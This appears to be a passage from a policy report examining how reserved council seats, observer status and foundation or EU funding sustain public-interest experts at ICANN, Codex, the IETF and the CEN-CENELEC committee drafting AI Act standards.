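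## Do reserved seats and observer status keep public-interest experts involved?

A reserved seat lasts until somebody changes the rules, while travel grants and training end when their funding does. When the holder of a seat leaves, a group has to find a successor. ICANN reserves six council votes for noncommercial users and lets At-Large advise the board and choose one board member. Accredited organisations at Codex can speak but not vote, and the IETF reserves no role for any group.

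ICANN's council seats have given noncommercial users bargaining power when they had allies. There is less evidence that reserved seats bring in new people. Reviewers of At-Large, ICANN's community for individual internet users, found the same small group moving between its posts.

### What six votes can and cannot stop

The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) has 30% of the council's votes, but its share of its own house matters more, because its six of the 13 votes there leave it one short of a majority. The commercial group also has six, and an appointee of ICANN's nominating committee has the remaining vote.

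ICANN's *Article 11 Generic Names Supporting Organization* (2018) sets different voting thresholds for different decisions. The table converts them into whole votes, first for the registries' and registrars' house, which has seven votes, and then for the other house, which has 13.

| Decision | Votes needed | Allies the six noncommercial councillors need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a report on an issue | 2 + 4, or a majority of either house | To get it: two in the other house, or one in their own |
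| Start a policy process within the GNSO's remit | 3 + 5, or more than two-thirds of either house | To get it: three in either house |
| Approve a policy | 4 + 7 | To stop it: one in their own house |
| Approve a policy by supermajority | 5 + 9, 6 + 7 or 4 + 10 | To stop it: one in their own house, or two in the other |

Suppose a working group recommends that registrars publish every domain owner's home address, and only the six noncommercial councillors object. The policy passes 7–0 in one house and 7–6 in the other. That counts as a supermajority, which makes the policy hard for the board to reject.

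If the nominating committee's appointee changes sides, the second vote becomes 6–7 and the policy fails, even though 13 of the 20 voting councillors supported it. If two registrars object instead, the policy still passes, but without a supermajority, so the board can reject it more easily.

So a great deal can depend on one appointee. Afnic also points out that these appointees can decide a vote when the groups within a house disagree. In 2011, noncommercial users had only one of the 16 votes on the committee that chose the appointees.

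### The dispute over who would fill the seats

Before ICANN reorganised the GNSO, noncommercial users had three council seats and commercial users had nine. In 2008 a board committee recommended equal numbers of seats. Gross (2011), in *Civil society involvement in ICANN*, describes the three-year dispute that followed. She chaired the noncommercial users' constituency (NCUC) for part of that time, so her account is partisan.

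According to Gross, trademark interests argued that the NCUC was too small to deserve six seats. The NCUC began recruiting worldwide, admitted individuals for the first time, and grew from 51 members in November 2008 to 202 in October 2010. This is the best evidence that the prospect of seats makes a group recruit. But some of the growth came from admitting individuals, and many of the new members may never have worked on a policy, since noncommercial users seldom attended policy working groups in 2008 and 2009.

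The next argument was about how to choose the six councillors. *Special Interests Seeking Power In ICANN's New Stakeholder Group* (Ermert, 2009) reports that the NCUC wanted all noncommercial members to vote together. Cheryl Preston, a professor at Brigham Young University, wanted separate constituencies to nominate councillors, because she said minorities and newcomers would otherwise have too little chance of being heard. She also supported a new "Cyber-Safety Constituency" with links to an anti-pornography campaign. Milton Mueller, a former NCUC chair, objected that any small group could then get a guaranteed seat by calling itself a constituency, and that the factions would waste their time on infighting.

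Mueller's worry was reasonable, since six seats are few to divide among competing factions. But Preston's point about newcomers also had merit. Westlake Governance found in 2015 that only one new constituency had formed since the reforms, with great difficulty, and that several other groups had tried and failed. It recommended that the constituencies within each group share that group's seats equally. In a later survey, one respondent complained that Westlake Governance had ignored much of what NCUC members told it.

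The board did not adopt the plan for separate constituencies, which Gross says ICANN's staff had also favoured. Instead, it appointed three of the six councillors itself for the first term. One was a trademark lawyer at the American Red Cross, another came from an Australian trade group for business users, and the third was Rafik Dammak, a Tunisian graduate student. Gross says only Dammak worked regularly with the noncommercial members.

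In June 2011 the house of 13 had to choose a member of ICANN's board. Gross reports that the other two appointees voted for the commercial candidate, who won. She thought a noncommercial victory would have been nearly certain if all six had voted together, but this seems to be wrong. Under the 2018 bylaws a candidate needs 60% of the house, or eight votes. If the same rule applied in 2011, six votes would have left the noncommercial candidate two short. The commercial group's six votes plus the two appointees' make exactly eight, so the appointees may well have decided the election. If they had voted with the noncommercial group, the most likely result would have been a deadlock.

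That same month the board approved the second noncommercial constituency, the one for non-profits. Gross called it a "Trojan horse" for big brands and feared that trademark interests would control the whole NCSG within a couple of years. One applicant was the US Olympic Committee, a non-profit. Mueller objected that only $66 million of its $250 million budget came from donations, and that most of the rest came from sources such as broadcasting rights. A rule that admits non-profits will let in organisations like this even if their main interest is protecting a brand.

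The takeover Gross predicted does not show up in later votes. ICANN's *NCSG Councilor votes on GNSO motions* records that all six noncommercial councillors voted in January 2016 for a report on services that keep domain owners' details private. The noncommercial councillors also voted together in 2019, when trademark interests were on the other side.

### The 2019 vote on domain owners' data

ICANN used to require registrars to publish domain owners' names and contact details in a directory called Whois. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, made this legally risky. ICANN's board issued emergency rules that would expire a year later, and the GNSO set up an expedited working group to write a permanent policy. The group produced its recommendations in about seven months.

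The GNSO Council (2019) transcript shows that the house of registries and registrars approved the policy 7–0 and the other house approved it 9–4. The roll call, checked against the council's attendance list, shows that the nine votes in favour came from all six noncommercial councillors, two councillors from the internet service providers and the nominating committee's appointee. The four opponents represented trademark owners and business users.

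An expedited policy needs a supermajority. Because registries and registrars were unanimous, seven votes in the other house were enough. Supporters outside the noncommercial group had only three votes there, so the policy needed at least four noncommercial votes to pass.

It's less clear that equal representation changed the outcome. If the house had kept the old ratio of nine commercial seats to three noncommercial ones, business users, trademark owners and internet service providers would have had three seats each. If everyone had still voted as they did, the three noncommercial councillors, the three for internet service providers and the appointee would have made seven votes, which was just enough.

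The noncommercial councillors also had the law and the registrars on their side. Registrars could be fined for publishing personal data illegally, so they had their own reason to support the policy. This fits Gross's view that noncommercial users need a business ally to be effective. The board adopted most of the recommendations in May 2019, according to the GNSO Council (2021).

The noncommercial side made concessions too. Ayden Férdeline told the council that his side had accepted several recommendations it considered outside the working group's remit. Only the commercial group had originally supported one of these, about using the data for ICANN's own technical research. Two of that group's three constituencies then voted against the whole report. Paul McGrady, who represented trademark interests, said the report claimed a consensus that did not exist. The council's chair replied that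 nobody in the working group had objected when its chair set out the levels of consensus.

Marie Pattullo, speaking for business users, said At-Large shared many of their concerns. If so, ICANN's two main bodies for the public disagreed about what the public needed. Hiding a website owner's address protects people who run controversial sites but can make fraudsters harder to trace. Reserving seats for the public interest doesn't settle which matters more.

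### What happens to comments without votes

People without a seat can still send ICANN their views. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a study by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues from Harvard's Berkman Center, collected about 100,000 messages from ICANN's mailing lists and online forums, with forum posts up to July 2003. It compared opinion on the forums with the board's decisions in four cases and found no strong correlation.

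In one case, VeriSign, which runs .com, wanted to sell places on a waiting list for domain names that might expire. The researchers sampled 252 comments, excluding those from the most prolific posters, and found 205 against the plan and 23 in favour. The council responsible for domain-name policy also recommended rejecting the plan, but ICANN's board approved it by 11 votes to two.

When ICANN chose new domain endings in 2000, the application for .law had 158 comments in favour and one against, but it failed an initial check of its technical and financial plans. The winning bid for .biz had one comment in favour and four against. In 2002 ICANN gave .org to the Internet Society, whose bid had four supporters and two opponents. A rival bid had 18 supporters and no opponents, but it had not met the technical requirements.

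These cases don't show that the board ignored good arguments. The researchers picked four examples, did not calculate a correlation, and left out bodies such as the GNSO, where they thought public participation was probably most effective. Most applications for new domain endings attracted very few comments. On the forums, 1% of users wrote 35% of the content, and registrars that stood to lose business from the waiting list encouraged people to oppose it. If the board had followed the majority, anyone able to organise a few hundred emails could have decided the result.

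Still, the findings suggest that open comment is a poor substitute for votes. A board can proceed despite 205 objections, but seven votes in a house of 13 can stop a policy. People probably won't keep commenting for six years if their comments make no visible difference. The waiting list also shows that a council's votes matter much less if the board can ignore them.

### At-Large's advice and its board seat

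Internet users once had a much bigger say at ICANN. In 2000 more than 75,000 people registered to vote online for five of its directors. ICANN ended these elections in 2002 as part of a wider reform. In one forum, all 46 people who took a side on the ICANN president's proposal opposed it.

ICANN's At-Large community now chooses one board director, although the original plan was for nine. A single director can question a proposal and explain how it would affect users, but can seldom change the outcome alone. Palfrey and colleagues found that 597 of the board's first 723 resolutions passed without a dissenting vote, and that only ten of the 42 people who had served as directors had ever voted no.

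At-Large therefore depends mainly on its advice. *Review of the ICANN At-Large Community* (Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues, 2017), a draft independent evaluation, drew on more than 100 interviews and 242 survey responses. About 80% of respondents, both inside and outside At-Large, thought ICANN took At-Large's advice into account at least somewhat.

Respondents were much less sure whom At-Large represented. About half of the At-Large respondents, and about three-quarters of those from the board and other ICANN bodies, did not think its member groups adequately represented users' opinions. When asked to describe At-Large, 58% of the outsiders and 30% of the At-Large respondents chose a statement that its members acted mainly in their own interests. Some of the outsiders belonged to groups that oppose At-Large in policy disputes, but At-Large's own members had no such reason to criticise it.

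The reviewers also heard repeatedly that a few people took turns in the leadership posts, which one ICANN employee called "musical chairs". They kept this criticism in the final report, describing a widespread perception of "an unchanging group of individuals" who were sincere but had struggled to get users' views into policy advice. ICANN quoted this passage when it announced the report.

An unchanging group is a success if retention is the only measure. These people had stayed for years without pay and knew how ICANN worked. At-Large produced 364 statements between 2003 and 2016, about 26 a year, and usually had 40 days to respond to a consultation. It is hard to consult some 200 local groups around the world in that time, so it is not surprising that a few experienced people wrote most of the advice. Critics elsewhere in ICANN called some of the advice shallow.

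The reviewers proposed strict term limits, fewer internal committees and fewer pieces of advice. They also wanted individual users to join policy working groups directly. At-Large's advisory committee, the ALAC, supported individual membership but rejected the reviewers' overall model. Term limits would have opened posts to newcomers, but some of the most knowledgeable volunteers might have left when their terms ended.

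Nearly half of the At-Large members who responded to the survey represented Internet Society chapters. An outside organisation with local branches can supply replacements when people leave, which may do more for continuity than a board seat. But At-Large is supposed to speak for all internet users, and it draws heavily on one network of enthusiasts.

### A voice without a vote at Codex

A non-governmental organisation that wants observer status at Codex must usually apply to the secretariat. According to Codex, the secretariat and the legal offices of FAO and WHO examine the application, and Codex's Executive Committee then makes a recommendation to the heads of the two agencies. An organisation that already has official relations with either agency only has to fill in a form.

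Non-governmental organisations applying for observer status must meet Codex's criteria, but these do not require independence from the food industry. Codex welcomes "industry and consumer associations" on the same terms, so a group representing pesticide makers can have the same status as one representing shoppers.

The International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns for breastfeeding, wants Codex to separate business organisations from public-interest ones. In July 2017 Codex held its first side event on the role of non-governmental organisations. Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017) complained that nearly all the other speakers' organisations had corporate funding or represented corporate interests. The panel included the Grocery Manufacturers Association and the World Sugar Research Organisation, but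 it also included an association of American officials who regulate animal feed, so even campaigners can find it hard to sort organisations into these two groups.

Codex observers can influence a text without voting if they persuade a few governments, because committees usually settle matters by consensus. The standard defence of the arrangement is that observers have no vote and only governments decide, which is formally correct and does limit what a trade association can do by itself. Excluding industry observers would still leave company employees on national delegations.

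A separate category would be more useful as a source of information, because a delegate from a small ministry could see at once that a scientific-sounding institute was backed by food companies. ICANN's experience suggests that organisations would then argue about which category they belonged in, as they did over the Olympic committee. Requiring every observer to publish its main funders would avoid some of these arguments, because Codex would not have to judge anyone's motives.

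IBFAN has attended Codex since 1995 despite having no vote. The right to speak made its work possible, but it also had a single cause and an organisation behind it. An advocate without that support would have found it much harder to return every year.

### Who takes over, and who has the time

The strongest argument for reserved seats is that somebody must fill them. GNSO councillors face term limits, so the noncommercial group regularly has to look for candidates and has a reason to train them. The IETF has no public-interest seats, so when a privacy expert leaves, nobody is responsible for finding a replacement. But the IETF also avoids disputes about who deserves such a seat.

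ICANN's term limits don't stop a small group from holding the seats indefinitely. After two terms a councillor normally has to sit out only one term, so about ten people could rotate through the six seats. Dammak, the student whom the board appointed in 2009, was on the council again in 2019 and was vice-chair of the group that wrote the policy on domain owners' data. He is an example of how a seat can help a newcomer who wants to stay, but we don't know how many other former councillors are still active.

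A seat also takes a lot of time. Murphy (2019), in *Trademark posse fails to block Whois privacy policy*, reported that the group's members had spent four to five hours a week on conference calls, in addition to intensive email discussions. Over seven months, the calls alone would take about 120 to 150 hours. Tatiana Tropina, a noncommercial councillor, and Michele Neylon, a registrar, both said that volunteers could not keep this up in the next phase. Murphy noted that a slower pace also suited their groups politically, because the next phase concerned trademark owners' access to the hidden data. But the complaint was probably also sincere, and the noncommercial group's seats were unpaid.

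Companies' arguments over votes at ICANN suggest that those votes have value. In 2016 ICANN's community bodies gained new powers, including the power to remove directors. The representatives of all three commercial constituencies on a drafting team opposed letting the GNSO council use those powers through its existing voting structure (GNSO, 2016). Noncommercial users had as many votes in that structure as the three commercial constituencies combined.

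The independent reviews that tested whether seat-holders represented anyone date from 2015 and 2017. Reviews also take up volunteers' time. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the board temporarily paused the requirement to start some other reviews, which cover ICANN-wide subjects, while a cross-community group works on reforming the whole review system. The reasons included overlapping reviews, the workload and delays in carrying out earlier recommendations.

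Fewer reviews would leave volunteers more time for policy. But if ICANN also cuts back its reviews of At-Large and the GNSO, members will have less independent evidence about whether the same few people hold the posts. ICANN could check this with less work by publishing each year how long every seat-holder has served, which working groups they joined and how many candidates stood for each seat.

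## Who has paid specialists to stay at the IETF for years?

The money has come mostly from foundations and universities. Since 2013 the Ford and MacArthur foundations have awarded about $4.7 million to two organisations that send specialists to the IETF and similar bodies. Universities have employed other public-interest experts, and some engineers raise the same concerns on their employers' time. The IETF is a good place to see what a salary adds, because outsiders face few other barriers. Anyone can join a mailing list for free and object to a draft without a seat or accreditation.

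### What a year of useful work costs

A specialist has to read each new version of the drafts she cares about, argue on the mailing list between meetings, and follow three week-long meetings a year. Understanding software also helps. David (2021), in *The IETF and Internet Freedom*, a post for the privacy-software developers at the Guardian Project, described a forum where "talk is cheap". Participants publish a specification, write programs that follow it, test them and revise the text. People who can't program can still contribute, but they need to know what goes wrong when others try to build their ideas.

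David thought discussion alone would probably not be enough, and wanted anti-censorship developers to help write the first implementations of important proposals. Some were already doing so for Encrypted Client Hello, which keeps network operators from seeing the name of the site a person is visiting.

The budget below is for a specialist who spends three working weeks at meetings and two days a week on drafts for another 45 weeks, a total of 105 days, or 44% of a working year. Only the registration price is a published figure. The cost of her time is based on $135,000 a year, the same invented figure as in the earlier domain-name example, and the travel costs are also a guess.

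| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 105 days of work | $59,000 |
| Flights and hotels for three meetings | $7,500 |
| Registration at the highest 2025 price | $3,600 |
| Total | about $70,000 |

If she attended remotely with a fee waiver, she would save $11,100, but somebody would still have to pay the other $59,000. A full-time specialist who travelled to every meeting would cost about $146,000.

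### The human rights research group

In October 2014 two human rights advocates proposed that the IETF study how its protocols affect people's rights. They set up the Human Rights Protocol Considerations group (HRPC) in the IRTF, the IETF's sister body for research. Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create* describes the group's three core members as a lawyer who ran a Brazilian digital-rights organisation, a technologist at a British free-expression group, and an American engineer with long experience of the IETF. About 75 people were active in the group between 2014 and 2017, with roughly a third each from companies, non-governmental organisations and universities.

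After three years of discussion, the group published RFC 8280, which gives engineers questions to ask about a draft, such as whether someone could use the protocol to censor a service. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated it seven years later. No working group has to follow either document.

The HRPC has lasted much longer than most grants. In 2025 Iwanska reported that ARTICLE 19, a London-based free-expression organisation, still led the HRPC, which was working on intimate partner violence. She also described the Public Interest Technology Group, an informal network that advocates formed in 2016. The network, which people join by nomination, shares news about standards. Its travel fund for people from underrepresented groups also covers meetings at ICANN and elsewhere.

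### What the foundations paid

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, got money for this work before ARTICLE 19 did. The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* lists two grants for its Internet Architecture project, though the second also paid for bringing technologists into policy debates in Washington. The MacArthur Foundation's *Article 19* first lists $10,000 in 2017 for civil-society travel to an IETF meeting in Prague. In 2019 the foundation gave the group $450,000 in flexible support covering more than four years.

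The Ford Foundation was more explicit about retention. Its first grant to ARTICLE 19 for this work was "to sustain civil society presence at technical standards bodies" (*Core support to the Digital Team*). A second grant with the same title overlapped with it. The largest lasted five years (*General support to advocate for secure and equitable internet standards*). Ford then supported the informal network (*Core support for the Public Interest Tech Group*) and renewed its funding for ARTICLE 19's specialists in 2025 (*Core support for Global Team Digital*).

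| Funder | Recipient | Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | CDT | 2013, for 2 years | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | CDT | 2015, for 3 years | $700,000 | $233,000 |
| Ford Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | April 2018 – December 2021 | $220,000 | $59,000 |
| Ford Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | July 2019 – June 2023 | $282,500 | $71,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | 2019, for 4 years 5 months | $450,000 | $102,000 |
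| Ford Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | September 2020 – August 2025 | $1,705,000 | $341,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | 2023, for 3 years 5 months | $300,000 | $88,000 |
| Ford Foundation | Public Interest Technology Group, through ARTICLE 19 | January 2024 – March 2026 | $350,000 | $156,000 |
| Ford Foundation | ARTICLE 19 | May 2025 – November 2027 | $300,000 | $116,000 |

Four of these grants ran throughout 2021 and together averaged about $570,000 a year, enough to pay for roughly four full-time specialists at the cost estimated above. They probably paid for fewer at the IETF, because ARTICLE 19 also worked at other standards bodies and ran a fellowship programme, and part of Ford's largest grant was for strengthening the organisation itself.

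The table leaves out some funding. The Ford Foundation says it has also backed standards work by CDT and by the American Civil Liberties Union, but gives no amounts.

### What happened when grants ended

MacArthur's last grant specifically for CDT's Internet Architecture project began in 2015 and lasted three years. The foundation lists no further grant to CDT until 2022, when it paid for research on how the US government buys AI. CDT's standards work continued. MacArthur still listed standards among CDT's areas of work in 2023, the year CDT and ARTICLE 19 published a guide to the IETF for public-interest advocates. This counts mildly against the prediction that groups shrink when a patron leaves, although Ford's support may have filled the gap.

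MacArthur's interests seem to have shifted. In 2026 it gave CDT $900,000 over three years for general operations, and the grant description mentions AI but not internet standards. CDT can spend general support on the IETF, but its managers will know that MacArthur asked about AI.

A harder test of the theory began in 2025, when Ford's funding started to fall. Early that year, its grants to ARTICLE 19 and the informal network averaged almost $500,000 a year. Since the end of March 2026, Ford's one remaining grant in the table has averaged $116,000 a year, about three-quarters less. Ford or others may have given money that the table doesn't include. If they haven't, and the theory is right, ARTICLE 19's staff should produce fewer drafts and reviews in 2026 and 2027, which can be checked in the IETF's public archives.

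Some work has outlasted the funding of the people who started it. An ARTICLE 19 fellow was helping to run a privacy research group when it gained official status at a meeting in March 2019. That was his last meeting as a fellow, but the group was still active in 2025.

### Why engineers resisted

Cath interviewed 65 people and spent two years observing the IETF to find out what happened when human rights advocates joined. Many engineers told her that standards had nothing to do with human rights because protocols connect machines, but the advocates thought the point of connecting machines was to connect people.

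Engineers also valued "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build things on the internet without asking a central authority. They saw standards as voluntary advice, and several pointed out that the IETF has no "protocol police". Some feared that human rights rules would make the IETF more like the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency where governments negotiate. Cath calls the underlying belief "protocol non-prescriptiveness", meaning that engineers should not dictate how people use their technology.

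The IETF has sometimes taken political positions. RFC 7258 declared mass surveillance an attack on the internet that protocol designers should try to resist. Engineers apparently accept a value more readily when violations of it are presented as a threat they can defend against. Cath found that advocates struggled most with social concerns that nobody could measure or test on the network.

By the time she wrote, only a few RFCs had included a section on human rights. In one of them, on password security, the author did not share the advocates' aims and used the section to praise the right to bear arms and present the protocol as a weapon against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc."

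Taking part was also socially difficult. After Cath spoke at a meeting of network operators, an audience member overheard one of them say that a "young female anthropologist" was pushing "all the wrong buttons". In 2020 a draft opposing terms such as "master/slave" in technical documents caused such a heated argument that the IETF's chair muted the discussion, possibly for the first time on that list. Iwanska passes on advice from experienced groups to offer questions and suggestions instead of firm criticism. This may well work, but newcomers would need more tact than many established participants show.

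Other researchers blame the advocates. Milton Mueller, the former chair of ICANN's noncommercial users, and Farzaneh Badiei argued in 2018 that the campaign was futile because it exaggerated how much protocols determine what happens in society. Cath was not neutral either, since she was one of RFC 8280's two authors and Ford helped pay for her research. But her finding that few engineers used the document is more credible because she helped write it.

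### A draft that its author withdrew

One of the best-documented attempts to change a draft concerned domain names. *Verification Code Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Gould, 2016) proposed an addition to the protocol that registrars use to send registrations to a registry. James Gould worked for Verisign, which runs .com. Under his proposal, an outside organisation would check a registration, for example to confirm that the buyer was a real person or that the name was not prohibited, and issue a digitally signed code as proof.

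A working group adopted the draft in October 2016, and advocates raised privacy concerns within weeks. Gurshabad Grover, the most persistent critic, arrived later. He worked for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, whose *Human rights review of the verification code extension for EPP* records that he sent the group a review in September 2018. He used RFC 8280 as his checklist. He also spoke at the group's meeting in November, and two weeks later Gould (2018) posted a new version that incorporated feedback from the meeting.

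Grover then offered the group two new sections of text. In *Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*, Grover (2018) warned that the extension could help governments censor domain names, and that the draft gave buyers no way to appeal a rejection. He wanted any company using the extension to tell customers exactly what information it would pass on.

John Levine, another participant, urged the group to ignore the text. Andrew Newton argued that a government able to impose these codes could already order a registry to remove a name, so the draft gave it no new power. Niels ten Oever, who co-wrote RFC 8280, replied that a standard makes such checks easier and more normal. He thought the IETF should not standardise the extension, or should at least describe the risks.

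Gould mainly objected that the IETF draft did not cover how the outside organisation did its checks. Grover answered by quoting the draft, which required that organisation to store proof of each check and allowed it to keep the customer's data. Five days later, after Levine had also questioned what belonged in the protocol, Gould (2019) offered to delete the quoted sentence from the next version if nobody objected.

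With this victory, the draft would no longer expressly allow the outside organisation to keep people's data, but Grover would also lose his best evidence that the organisation's conduct was the working group's business. In February Gould (2019) again asked to see Grover's latest text, while maintaining that the group was not qualified to settle policy questions.

Minutes from the IETF (2019) record that the draft's authors had withdrawn it by 25 March. It expired in July. The minutes give no reason for the withdrawal, and Verisign may have lost interest, so it would be wrong to credit Grover with stopping the draft. He can fairly claim that his comments contributed to changes in the text and kept the privacy problems under discussion for six months. Registries could still use the extension privately, since that doesn't require an IETF standard.

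At the same meeting, the group discussed a tool for searching domain records by details such as the owner's name. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, an engineer at the French registry Afnic, called it dangerous, and Grover agreed. Newton, who had argued against Grover's earlier text, said servers must not allow such searches until they had verified who was asking. He and another engineer wanted a general document on privacy in domain records. One of the chairs asked whether the group had the expertise to write it. That question is a strong argument for having someone like Grover in the group.

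### A proposal without a draft

In *Approaching the IETF*, Dan Sexton describes a less successful attempt. As chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, he wanted the IETF to consider ways of blocking this material without exposing what people read. He raised the idea at a London meeting in November 2022, and 30 to 40 people attended a side meeting he held in Yokohama the following March.

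Some of them told Sexton that the IETF had already had this argument. He replied that he hadn't been part of it, and that new online safety laws in Britain and the European Union were a good reason to look again. Others feared that any filter would eventually block more than abuse material. Sexton concluded that he should have brought a practical example, and decided not to hold another side meeting on the subject without an Internet-Draft.

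Daniel Karrenberg, a former IETF working group chair, commented under the article that Sexton's reply would "get you nowhere". In his experience, newcomers had to learn a group's past decisions and build on them. Andrew Campling answered that ignoring new laws was unreasonable, and that many newcomers never came back after their first meeting, partly because of the IETF's culture.

Sexton had a salary and a travel budget, so money for a trip was not enough. He lacked a draft and years of contacts, but he was also promoting an idea that many participants disliked. We can't tell from one case how much each factor mattered. A charity that paid someone to work on filtering at the IETF for five years might still fail, but engineers would at least have a detailed proposal to evaluate.

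### Universities and employers

Ten Oever stayed at the IETF by changing jobs. He had earlier worked for ARTICLE 19, but by December 2018 he was a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and he was still at the university when the revised human rights guidelines came out in 2024. The guidelines list no employer for his co-author, Grover, who had reviewed the Verisign draft six years earlier. Both had stayed for as long as ICANN took to write its policy on new domain endings.

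A university can employ an expert and has no product to defend. Public and charitable research money can also pay experts for a limited time. A doctoral studentship from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, helped support Cath's fieldwork. The IRTF offers travel grants to doctoral students and early-career academics, but someone else has to pay for their time.

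Universities, however, mainly reward publications. Two years spent correcting other people's drafts may help internet users a lot but barely improve a lecturer's chances of promotion. It is easier to get papers out of studying the IETF than working in it, so academic jobs probably produce more researchers like Cath than reviewers like Grover.

Industry employers also pay for some of this work, usually without meaning to. About a third of the HRPC's active participants came from companies, and Bortzmeyer worked for a registry when he objected to the search tool. These engineers aren't public-interest experts under the definition used here, but they are valuable allies because they already have the time, the technical skill and the respect of their colleagues.

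### Whom funded advocates answer to

Unelected foundations decide which causes get a specialist. Sexton, drawing on Cath's research, observed that the advocacy groups most respected at the IETF, including ARTICLE 19 and CDT, tend to share the engineers' concern for privacy and dislike of government interference. He wanted more attention to children's safety. Both sides can reasonably claim to speak for ordinary users, but Ford and MacArthur have paid for years of work by the privacy advocates.

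The usual reply is that engineers answer to their employers. One engineer told Cath that connectivity was "about money" and cited Google's work on QUIC, a faster way of sending data. Gould's employer sells registrations in .com, so it had a direct interest in a protocol for registering domain names. Ford doesn't sell anything that depends on the wording of a draft, so its influence is less worrying in any particular dispute.

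The funder's influence over which disputes specialists take up is a bigger problem. A specialist whose grant is for free expression will naturally look for threats to free expression, and may need some successes to report before the grant is up for renewal. General support, like most of MacArthur's money for ARTICLE 19, leaves more room for subjects the funder didn't think of. Both foundations also publish their grants, which helps anyone who doubts an advocate's motives see who pays.

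The IETF's rules also offer some protection, because a chair is supposed to judge an objection on its merits, whoever funds the person raising it. But someone has to raise it first. If no funder cares about a group of users, a bad draft can be approved without anyone noticing how it would affect them.

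## Who speaks for the public when detailed AI rules are written?

In the European Union, a 2012 law on technical standards, Regulation 1025/2012, gives groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses a right to take part in setting standards. The EU also pays these groups to take part, so they don't depend entirely on foundations. They are now helping to write the standards for the EU's AI Act. Regular funding has kept them involved for several years, but they have no vote, and the committee they work in doesn't publish its membership.

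### Why the standards matter

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Many of its rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, employment or critical infrastructure. A company that sells one has to manage its risks, use suitable data and let people oversee it. But the Act often doesn't specify how much is enough. For instance, it requires the remaining risk to people's rights to be "acceptable" but doesn't set a limit on bias.

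The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its five working groups are writing standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

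When a draft is ready, the national bodies collect public comments and normally vote on the final text. The Commission then checks whether the standard fits the AI Act and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, authorities that think the company's system breaks the law have to prove it. Codex standards have a similar effect in trade disputes. A company may ignore the EU standard and show compliance another way, but most will probably follow it because that is easier.

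*Bias baked in* (2025) is a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In it, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explains that a company could complete every step a standard lists for finding and correcting bias in training data and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that standards about process make it harder to enforce a particular outcome. A public-interest expert therefore has to notice when a draft requires a procedure where it should set a limit.

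JTC 21's standards are for high-risk uses, so they affect a frontier model mainly when somebody builds it into a high-risk product. The rules for frontier models themselves are in a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### What the EU pays for

Four organisations have a special status under the 2012 law. In February 2026 the European Commission described their funding and their work at JTC 21 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

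| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grants per year | Work at JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1,370,000 | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions |
| SBS | Small businesses | €1,650,000 | Runs the working group on risk and quality management |

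SBS gets the most money, but it represents firms, so its experts don't count as public-interest experts in this report. The other three receive about €2.6 million a year between them for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. ETUC's grant might pay for two or three full-time specialists at the cost estimated earlier for the IETF. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering members' feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job.

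The Commission says EU funding for the four groups grew between 2015 and 2023 and covers most of their costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient and that experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Both may be right, because many civil-society experts at JTC 21 come from other groups, which have no standing grant. Even the four complained of long processes, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people with the right skills, according to the Commission's evaluation.

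The EU also pays for fellowships through a programme called StandICT, which has given more than 900 European experts over €7 million in total to work on international digital standards. That is roughly €7,800 each, which might cover a few trips or several weeks of work.

### Rights without votes

According to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), the four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying. Their experts have the same rights as everyone else in the working groups, which draft the standards. In the committees above them, which take the main decisions, they are observers and can't vote. They are therefore better placed than observers at Codex, but only while a text is in a working group.

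National standards bodies hold the votes and form their positions in their own committees. A consumer group can join one of these committees, usually for a fee, but few have. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society accounted for about 4% of the members of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one.

A multinational can take part in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries supporting the same view, who turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, so they couldn't just vote for what Microsoft wanted. But a delegation's leader usually has the time to influence the committee's position beforehand.

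The four organisations have weaker rights at ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies, where they must apply to each committee separately and its members vote on whether to admit them. This matters in Europe because about 34% of CEN's standards and 74% of CENELEC's began as international ones. ISO is leading the work on how AI systems should log their activity, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. When the international committee on AI met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter on AI standards could attend in person.

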